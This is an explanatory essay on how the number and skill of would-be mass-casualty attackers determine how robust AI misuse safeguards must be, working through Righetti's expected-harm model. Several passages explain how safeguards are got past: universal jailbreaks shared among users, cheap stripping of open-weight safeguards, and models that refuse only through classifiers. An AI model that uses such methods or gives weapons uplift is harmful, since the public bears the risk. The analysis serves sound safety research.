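# How the number and skill of potential mass-casualty attackers determine how robust AI safeguards must be

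## What does it mean for AI safeguards to be robust enough?

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI model from helping someone do serious harm. For the most capable models, that harm includes mass-casualty attacks, which are intended to kill many people at once. The usual concern is a biological or chemical weapon. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a page from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, defines safeguards more narrowly as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The broader definition also includes identity checks and account bans, which provide much of the protection against a person who keeps trying.

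People defeat AI safeguards and will continue to. Developers can influence how much time, money and skill this takes, but whether that is enough depends largely on facts about the world outside the model, such as how many people would use it to attempt mass murder. A safeguard that stops most of them may be adequate if there are five such people a year, but may be hopelessly inadequate if there are five thousand.

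### The layers on a deployed model

A chatbot's most visible safeguard is its refusal to answer dangerous questions, which developers instill through refusal training. Several other layers usually surround it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that uses the layers they expect leading companies to use. One classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, screens every request before it reaches the model. Another checks the request and answer together and can block the answer. The developer temporarily suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also pays people who report ways around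 the safeguards, buys such methods on black markets if they become cheap enough for an amateur to afford, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on the methods it has found.

Commercial products combine these layers differently, sometimes on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In the 5.2 release of November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and an older model answers instead, while life scientists can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug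 development that shares its weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) with GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship at the time. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on one test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Rosalind refused 9.4%. OpenAI offers Rosalind only to organisations it has approved.

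The robustness of safeguards depends partly on which layer refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, partly with the biological classifiers switched off. One task asked for help in slipping orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that every version refused every request with all production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the classifiers off. An ordinary user would not have noticed that the early version relied almost entirely on its classifiers, which a clever user can get past and which can be deliberately turned off for a trusted customer. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on this task even without the classifiers.

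Another kind of safeguard limits what the model knows. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of the training data altogether. This would hinder some legitimate research, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that he thinks the trade-off is probably worth it. The idea is especially appealing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developers cannot enforce any controls after release. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested.

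### Jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only once or on one kind of question, but a universal jailbreak works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a version the model answers as if it had no restrictions, and that a computer can run or a person can apply with trivial effort.

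The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because an attack on this scale takes many questions over weeks or months. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one at each obstacle, and each failed search risks a ban. Someone with a universal jailbreak needs only that one. They may not even have found it themselves, because hobbyists and researchers with no wish to hurt anyone also look for jailbreaks, and some share what they find. So the person who uses a jailbreak may be much less skilled than the person who discovered it.

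Uplift is how much using an AI model increases an attacker's chance of success. A model can score very well on biology questions and still provide little uplift. Transformer describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. The trial shows that novices can have access to the relevant knowledge and still fail to produce a working result, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because it used models from mid-2025.

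### Why perfect robustness is the wrong standard

Nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards perfectly robust, short of switching the model off. Guerra's working assumption is that there will always be some way around any single intervention, for closed models as well as open ones. In its registration statement for a stock-market listing, Anthropic also describes its safeguards against misuse as imperfect and mentions cases in which people bypassed them. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the statement in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026).

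Strict safeguards also cause inconvenience, mostly to harmless users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because so many of the blocks were false alarms. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. In early testing, version 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer requests than 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as before. If so, some of the earlier strictness inconvenienced users without improving safety.

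A would-be attacker who gets an answer out of a model still has to obtain materials, make the agent, test it, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at any of these steps. Some attackers could also get the same information elsewhere, so past a certain point, making one model harder to jailbreak mostly leads them to get it another way.

If safeguards can't be perfect, developers need a threshold for "robust enough". Suppose a red team (people whom a developer pays to attack its own safeguards) needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the safeguards are good enough. The AI Security Institute describes the problem as finding measures of safeguard strength and then setting thresholds on them for a given level of risk. In the approach proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer first sets a limit, T, on expected large-scale harm, counted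 for instance in deaths per year. The developer then has to argue, with evidence, that the model and its safeguards stay under T. Safeguards are robust enough, on this approach, if they are hard enough to defeat that expected harm stays below the limit. Experiments can't determine T, so somebody has to decide how much added risk is acceptable in exchange for the model's benefits. A developer that never states a limit still makes that decision, but not openly.

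### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per year, and in its simplest form it is a product:

*expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success*

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people. On average, one attempt succeeds each year, so expected deaths are 10,000 a year. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success or the deaths per success would reduce that to 5,000. A developer that misjudges the number of attackers will therefore misjudge expected deaths by as much as one that misjudges the effectiveness of its classifiers by the same proportion.

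These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would first have to define what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only cases where a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on the project. A looser definition that includes idle questions would raise the first factor and lower the second. Either definition can work as long as both factors use the same one. In Clymer and colleagues' full model, the chance of success also grows with the time an attacker spends.

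Some of the expected harm would exist without any AI. If the 1% chance of success applies to attackers using a model with no safeguards, and their chance without AI would be 0.2%, then 2,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths would happen anyway and the model adds 8,000. Safeguards on the model can reduce only those 8,000. I will now set a limit of 1,000 added deaths a year, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and vary only the number of attempts.

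| Attempts per year | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with an unsafeguarded model | Deaths the model adds | Share of the uplift that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | none |
| 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 98.75% |

Every row assumes the same model. It meets the limit without safeguards when there are ten attempts a year, but when there are a thousand, safeguards that removed 95% of the uplift would still leave four times the permitted harm.

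Of the three factors, safeguards mainly reduce the chance of success. Attackers have less time to work on the weapon when they must hunt for jailbreaks and replace banned accounts, and some give up. Safeguards may also reduce the number who try, since a ban or the prospect of a report to the police could deter people. Clymer and colleagues leave out this effect by holding the number of attempts fixed. Guerra asks whether a model could instead motivate someone to cause harm, which would increase the number who try.

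Deaths per successful attack depend mostly on factors that a chatbot's safeguards don't affect, such as how soon doctors notice an outbreak and how fast a government responds. But if a model would help an already capable attacker build something deadlier, refusing that help also lowers deaths per successful attack. Measures outside the model can also cut the chance of success for everyone, including attackers who use no AI. Screening DNA orders is the standard example, and Manheim thinks the vast majority of useful work on biological risk is of this kind and has nothing to do with AI.

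### Too few to matter, or one is enough

One camp starts from the first factor, arguing that very few people ever seek mass casualties and that those who do rarely have the training to cause them. Manheim says that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them.

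The opposing claim is that a low yearly rate of attempts offers little reassurance, because a single success could be worse than every terrorist attack on record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that there are many malicious people of average ability, and that if AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

Transformer, which sets out both positions, also reports why the disagreement is hard to settle. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge has been holding people back or something else has. If it is lack of knowledge, AI removes the obstacle.

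### Why the question is live in late 2026

For years this was an argument about future models. OpenAI's safety rules have a "High" level for biological and chemical capability, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated a model as High as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. It treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models the same way in July 2026. OpenAI's wording was firmer for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company as having determined that both models "meet" the High threshold. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals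 in response.

SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra support the same conclusion. On a test of practical virology problems, the model correctly answered about 61% of the questions it did not refuse, while human experts scored 21.6%. The test measures knowledge, and the Active Site trial shows why this is not the same as measuring the ability to produce a weapon.

Anthropic said in an October 2026 filing that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The company has not concluded that its newest model crosses its second biological threshold, CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. Not all suspicious users are amateurs. In September 2026, Anthropic said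 it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

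## How many people try to kill on a mass scale?

People attempt mass murder with biological or chemical weapons so rarely that nobody can measure the yearly rate directly. Researchers estimate it from a short list of past cases and from comparisons with more common kinds of violence. For one type of attack, an engineered epidemic, their estimates range from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people per year, a factor of five million. Both extremes are implausible, but the estimates between them still differ enough to change what safeguards have to achieve.

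### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The clearest case of people who wanted to kill without limit is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, the group turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (14 according to Transformer) and injuring thousands. The original plan could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands.

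Six years later, someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States and killed five people, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivins, an anthrax microbiologist. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes his suspected motive as winning political sympathy for continuing his own vaccine research. Ivins had the right training for a mass-casualty attack but seems not to have wanted mass death, unlike Aum, which wanted the end of the world and killed 13 people.

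Training alone seems to turn very few people into attackers. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer. Many more people have advanced biological expertise than in 2001, when the anthrax letters were sent, but nobody has used it to carry out a worse attack.

### What the plot databases count

Lists of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are not a direct measure of the attacker pool, because their totals depend heavily on what the compilers include. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, draws on several of these lists. In the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, he finds 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain such a weapon. In 263 of them, the terrorists obtained one, whether or not they killed anyone with it.

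Individuals acting alone made 82 of those attempts, and 48 of the 82 involved biological agents. In most of the 48, the attacker sought toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and that do not spread from person to person. Excluding toxins leaves 13 cases between 1993 and 2024. Carus (2001) counted only terrorists interested in biological weapons and found 14 cases in the whole twentieth century. In eight of them, the terrorists acquired what they sought.

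None of these lists shows how many people would have caused an epidemic if they could. To estimate this, Rose Hadshar built a database of organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons between 1970 and 2024 and judged whether each would have sought a pandemic agent had the biology been feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda, Islamic State and RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group it considered enlightened. Giving the possible cases less than full weight brings the total to about two and a half.

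The relevant number of past attackers therefore depends on which threat a developer is worried about, since 581 is far too high for epidemics and two and a half is far too low for home-made poisons.

### Four ways to estimate the rate of attempts

Righetti estimates how many people per million would, in a given year, put at least a month of serious effort into making a virus to cause an epidemic. He uses a month because the laboratory work takes at least that long. The estimate excludes people who would tell a pollster that a pandemic might benefit the planet, or who would press a button to start one, but would not put in that work. It covers only individuals and very small groups, and leaves out states, anthrax and chemical weapons, so his figures describe only some of the potential attackers.

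| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN plots | about 0.01 | rough guess for science graduates |
| Other kinds of violence | about 0.1 | rough guess, allowing for unrecorded attempts |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | lower bound |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | up to 100 | upper bound |

Righetti bases his estimate of the rate of attempts on 13 lone individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, so he counts 6.5 science graduates. He divides this by 630 million person-years (21 million graduates over 30 years) to get about 0.01 attempts per million person-years. This figure could be too high, because most of the 13 might never have wanted an epidemic, or too low, because other plotters may have escaped notice. He assumes that the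 two errors roughly cancel. Elsewhere in the same report, he describes the rate as two cases in 30 years, which would give only 0.003 per million person-years with the same number of graduates.

Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with crimes that have better records to judge whether it is likely to be rarer. Commercial pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft at a rate of about one per 3 million pilot-years, and the United States has had about one mass shooting per 12 million adult person-years. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than either. But he suspects that many attempts go unrecorded, and settles on the rate at which Americans plot to assassinate their president. There have been 32 publicly listed plots since the Second World War.

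That comparison appears to contain a mistake. The main text treats the plots as 32 per 400 million person-years, which gives the table's rate of 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million, and the appendix is right. An average of 175 million adults over about 80 years is 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in 14 billion is one per 440 million. A rate of 0.1 would also make attempts at an engineered epidemic slightly more common than American mass shootings, which would be plausible only if a very large number of attempts had stayed hidden.

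**Extremist beliefs.** This estimate starts with the 210 million Americans of working age and multiplies by a series of fractions. Righetti estimates that 0.05% to 0.5% of them hold beliefs whose extreme form could justify an epidemic: that the world must be destroyed to save it, that humanity is evil, or that industrial society has to collapse. He gets this share by comparing the sizes of online communities, which surely include some people who are joking. He then assumes that 2% to 8% would support the violent version of the belief, and multiplies by up to four because people with these beliefs may be readier to endorse violence. Between one in 600,000 and one in 6,000 of the remaining group would act in a given year, and 10% to 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic.

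The median result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or one a decade, which is 0.0005 a year per million. Righetti calls this a lower bound because he looks at only three ideologies, and some people want to commit mass violence before they find a reason for it. The range depends on several fractions that he largely had to guess.

Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) what share of people in different groups would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Their answers implied between 1 and 100 per million for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and between 0.01 and 100 per million for science graduates. The top of the second range would mean 2,000 of the roughly 20 million science graduates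 working on such a weapon in 2026. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question. Still, both the specialists and the superforecasters thought trained biologists were far more likely to try than anyone else, and his final figures reflect this.

### From the estimates to a number of attackers

Righetti gives the historical comparisons more weight than the survey. The last column below multiplies his rates by his group sizes, a calculation he does not make.

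| Group | People | Attempts per million per year (his range) | Attempts per year if the rate holds for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.045, or one in 22 years |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) | 2 |

A biologist with a doctorate is thirty times as likely to attempt a mass killing as someone without a science degree, but there are so few of these biologists that most attempts would come from people with little chance of success. Righetti's six-parameter model, which the next section covers, applies the rates only to people who could make and release a virus, so the number of serious attackers is far smaller.

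The last column totals about 2.6 attempts a year, or roughly 80 in three decades. The CBRN database lists only 13 lone individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins over about the same period, and few of them are known to have wanted an epidemic. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the rates are too high, especially the rate for people without a science degree.

There is another reason to suspect that the main text's headline figures are too high. Its 0.03 for science graduates is roughly the geometric mean of the 0.01 from past plots and the 0.1 from assassinations. If the assassination figure should be 0.0025, that mean drops to 0.005. The appendix's overall guess is even lower, at one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The appendix therefore supports a rate for science graduates about thirty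 times lower than the main text's.

The long absence of attacks by trained biologists is strong evidence against the survey's highest answers, but it does little to distinguish between lower ones. At 0.3 per million per year, 150,000 biologists would make about one attempt in 25 years, and that attempt might well fail. Twenty-five years without a known attack would therefore be unsurprising at a rate of either 0.3 or 0.03. At 100 per million, 15 biologists would make an attempt each year, and somebody would surely have noticed.

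### Why so few people try

Most terrorists want attention for a cause or some political effect rather than as many deaths as possible, and a bomb or an assassination is a much easier way to get it. Righetti points to possible exceptions, including doomsday cults, anti-natalists (who think it is wrong to bring people into the world) and violent environmentalists, for whom mass death could be the goal. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that both Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to bring down industrial society, might have tried using viruses if they had had access to modern biology.

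Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should be exterminated. They are reassured that an individual would find it much harder than a group to act on that decision, and that a group needs a shared belief. Few ideologies call for the end of the world, and most believers in an apocalypse are content to wait for it. Their subject is human extinction, a far more demanding aim than a mass-casualty attack. But their argument still raises a concern about AI, because a model that could replace skilled accomplices would let one person act without a group, weakening one of the main reasons to expect few serious attempts.

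Attackers may also be afraid of killing their own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Someone acting alone has fewer people to protect, and members of some online communities have discussed releasing pathogens and accepted that the deaths would be indiscriminate. This fear probably holds back organisations with a population to defend, but it offers much less protection against isolated individuals, who are the people Righetti's estimates cover.

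Difficulty also affects which attacks people attempt. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots, and al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, though they went ahead with it. A new kind of attack can also appeal to attackers because it is new and shocking, and heavy coverage of a dangerous virus might prompt several attempts at once. There is little sign of this so far. COVID-19 had as much coverage as any virus could, but it does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

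Of these explanations for the small pool, AI could most directly change difficulty, by making an attempt that once looked hopeless seem worth a few months of work. The historical rate of attempts would then be a poor guide to the future.

### What the public record misses

Databases often miss plots that the police stop early or the plotter abandons. In the United States, local and state authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and they may choose not to publicise a case. For example, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison found in castor beans, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the rate of public incidents.

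Their figure is an impression, and people who work on ricin cases may well overestimate the danger. But if it is even roughly right, it matters a great deal, because multiplying the corrected assassination rate of 0.0025 by thirty gives 0.075, close to the 0.1 that looked like a mistake. An epidemic weapon is much harder to make than ricin, so there may be fewer hidden attempts to make one, but nobody outside government can check. Righetti thinks agencies with access to private information could reduce the uncertainty more than further academic work could.

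Failed attempts that nobody noticed barely change estimates of how much harm attackers have done without AI, but they can greatly increase estimates of how much harm a capable model could add. Suppose there are ten known attempts, one of which succeeded, and another ninety people tried and failed without being noticed. The number of attempts is then ten times higher than it seemed, but the chance of success drops from 10% to 1%, so past harm is unchanged. Now suppose an AI model adds five percentage points to everyone's chance of success. That adds half a success on average among the ten known attackers, but five among all hundred.

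The record also leaves out people who never started because they expected to fail. Righetti suspects that someone facing a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone facing three months and a 20% chance. He does not model this formally, but in his scenario where AI helps substantially with both laboratory work and planning, he doubles the rate from 0.03 to 0.06 per million for science graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 for others. He keeps the rate for biology PhDs at 0.3. The doubling is a judgement, and no data show whether the increase should be twofold or twentyfold.

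The number of attackers rises and falls even when technology doesn't change. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and people with no link to a group carried out about half of them. An average over several decades hides swings of that size, so a safeguard built for the average year would face more attackers in the worst years than it was designed to handle.

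### Violent attackers who used chatbots

Since the beginning of 2025, attackers' conversations with AI models have provided a new source of evidence. On New Year's Day 2025, a man shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws on obtaining them, according to MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. The local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

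In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused, a student, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT. Futurism's *The Florida Mass Shooter's Conversations With ChatGPT* reports that on the day of the shooting he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. He wanted attention and a gun was enough to get it, as sceptics of a large attacker pool would predict. A victim's widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped him plan. In The Western Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), a company spokesman replies that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm.

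The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the research group Tech Against Terrorism has collected 30 cases connected with AI, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The deadliest case with published details is a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. The group links it to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. The death toll counts everyone killed in the attacks, including any who would have died even if the attackers had had only a search engine.

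The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, is a separate, narrower collection. It examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters, and counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. A few dozen cases worldwide in under two years is a small number compared with the number of people who use chatbots, but a large one compared with the 13 lone individuals in three decades of biological plots. This suggests that violent people will ask a chatbot for help if they have access to one.

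The Delhi bombers and the school attackers seem to have wanted mass casualties in the ordinary sense of killing several people at once. But the attacks described here involved guns, knives or conventional explosives, and the largest death tolls were around a dozen. None is a known attempt to kill thousands with a pathogen or a chemical weapon. The scientists whom Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 are closer to that kind of threat, but doing work that could support a biological weapon does not prove that anyone meant to use one.

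The intentions of organised groups are harder to judge. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied how Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, use AI. Her evidence comes from 57 interviews with 27 former members, Ingram reports in *The handler was the app*. They described using chatbots for ordinary fighting, including learning to jump trenches on motorcycles, and eighteen fighters died practising the jumps. Some also told her that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, according to a passage by Juelich quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Considering such a weapon falls well short of working on one for a month. These are also the recollections of people who have left, and they may not know what the leaders seriously intended. But they are direct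 testimony of interest that a database of attempts would never include.

Developers may now know more about the pool of potential attackers than anyone who relies on public records. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* summarises evidence to a British public inquiry that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of credible and imminent attack planning to law enforcement in a single quarter. That is several times the number of plots in either published collection, though a referral is only a suspicion, and most presumably concern conventional violence. The company's count can also miss attackers. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's account over repeated questions about gun violence, but judged that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. She killed eight people in British Columbia early the next year.

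## How is expected harm calculated from attacker numbers and success rates?

Multiplying attempts by the chance of success and the deaths per success is easy once somebody has supplied the three numbers. The chance of success is the awkward one, because no lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic and there is no record to count from. Righetti gets around this by dividing the calculation into six factors, most of which he can at least compare with something people have measured:

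*expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

The model covers only individuals and groups of up to five who engineer a virus. It therefore excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the clearest historical case, which had more than five members working on its weapons.

### The six factors

Righetti starts by estimating one of the better-documented factors, the number of people who have a given level of training and could afford the equipment. About 2,600 people a year earn doctorates in laboratory biology in the United States. He multiplies this by 16 for the graduating classes that are still of working age and learned relevant skills, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking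 it against private sources.

Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus, with influenza as the benchmark, if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. It takes into account that most people would give up within months. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources and courses. In a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues, twelve experts gave novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled people a 55 to 75% chance. Righetti's survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for the biologists. He settles on 1% for the graduates and 20% for the biologists.

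Someone who could make the virus in a well-run laboratory still has to obtain the materials, set up somewhere to work, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti calls this operational success and compares it with other difficult crimes. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, but only 2 of the 32 plots against American presidents injured their target. He also calculates that if four obstacles each stop 30% of the people who reach them, 24% get past all four.

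For the share who try, he uses the rates already discussed.

Most releases would probably not cause an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths. He estimates a 40% chance that any known virus design would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds some of his reasoning in case it helps an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. His survey is little help because respondents split into two camps over whether a suitable design exists.

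Righetti estimates deaths per epidemic from the history of natural outbreaks, using an average of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A small chance of an enormous epidemic accounts for much of that average. Most of the estimates he compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

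The table gives the values he uses. Where there is an arrow, the second number applies in his main AI scenario.

| Factor | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
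| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's summary table labels the operational factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses it in his calculations as the share who succeed. For example, about 33,000 biologists pass the laboratory stage in his model, and he multiplies that number by roughly two thirds to get the 22,000 who could also complete the attack. The label would also imply that police stop trained biologists more often than amateurs, but he argues the opposite.

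A reader who believed the label would count about 306,000 capable people instead of the 124,000 that the table's values give. Stricter screening of DNA orders should lower this factor, but the same reader would raise it to represent more attackers being stopped, which would increase expected deaths in the calculation.

The value also varies within the report. For science graduates it is 26% in the results tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text that explains it. Using 50% for everyone except the biologists would raise the number of capable people from 124,000 to 220,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise much less, from 0.16% to 0.20%, because the biologists, whose value stays the same, contribute most of the baseline risk.

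### From the factors to deaths per year

Of the 150,000 biologists, a fifth could do the laboratory work and two thirds of those could complete the attack, which leaves about 20,000 people. At a rate of 0.3 per million per year, they would produce about one release every 170 years. Adding the other two groups shortens this to about one every 120 years. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%, or about one every 600 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected harm is about 4,100 deaths a year.

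The same numbers fit the simpler formula, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success. At the 2.6 attempts a year calculated earlier, each attempt has about a 0.06% chance of causing an epidemic.

Righetti's headline figure is 2,000 deaths a year, half of what multiplying his point estimates would give, because he runs a Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer picks a value for each factor at random from its plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. He reports the median result, with a 90% range that excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results.

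| | Baseline, simulated (90% range) | Baseline, point estimates multiplied | AI scenario, simulated (90% range) | AI scenario, point estimates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could make and release a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 124,000 | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 1.13 million |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.16% | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.14% |
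| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 4,100 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 28,000 |

Righetti calls the baseline figure of 2,000 deaths a year "expected deaths", but expected harm is an average and his figure is a median. When a few simulated outcomes are far worse than the rest, they pull the average well above the median. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms form a bell curve), ranges this wide imply averages about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario. A developer that has promised to keep expected harm below a limit should compare that limit with these averages.

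### What AI changes

In Righetti's main scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. AI also lets graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9, compared with an average of 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. The scenario leaves out safeguards and other new protections to show what they would be worth. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life.

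The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable are science graduates and people with no science degree, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try than biologists. In the point estimates, biologists fall from 16% of capable people to under 4%. The average capable person is therefore less dangerous than before, even though Righetti also doubles the rate of trying among the two larger groups. Without that doubling, the risk would rise only about fourfold.

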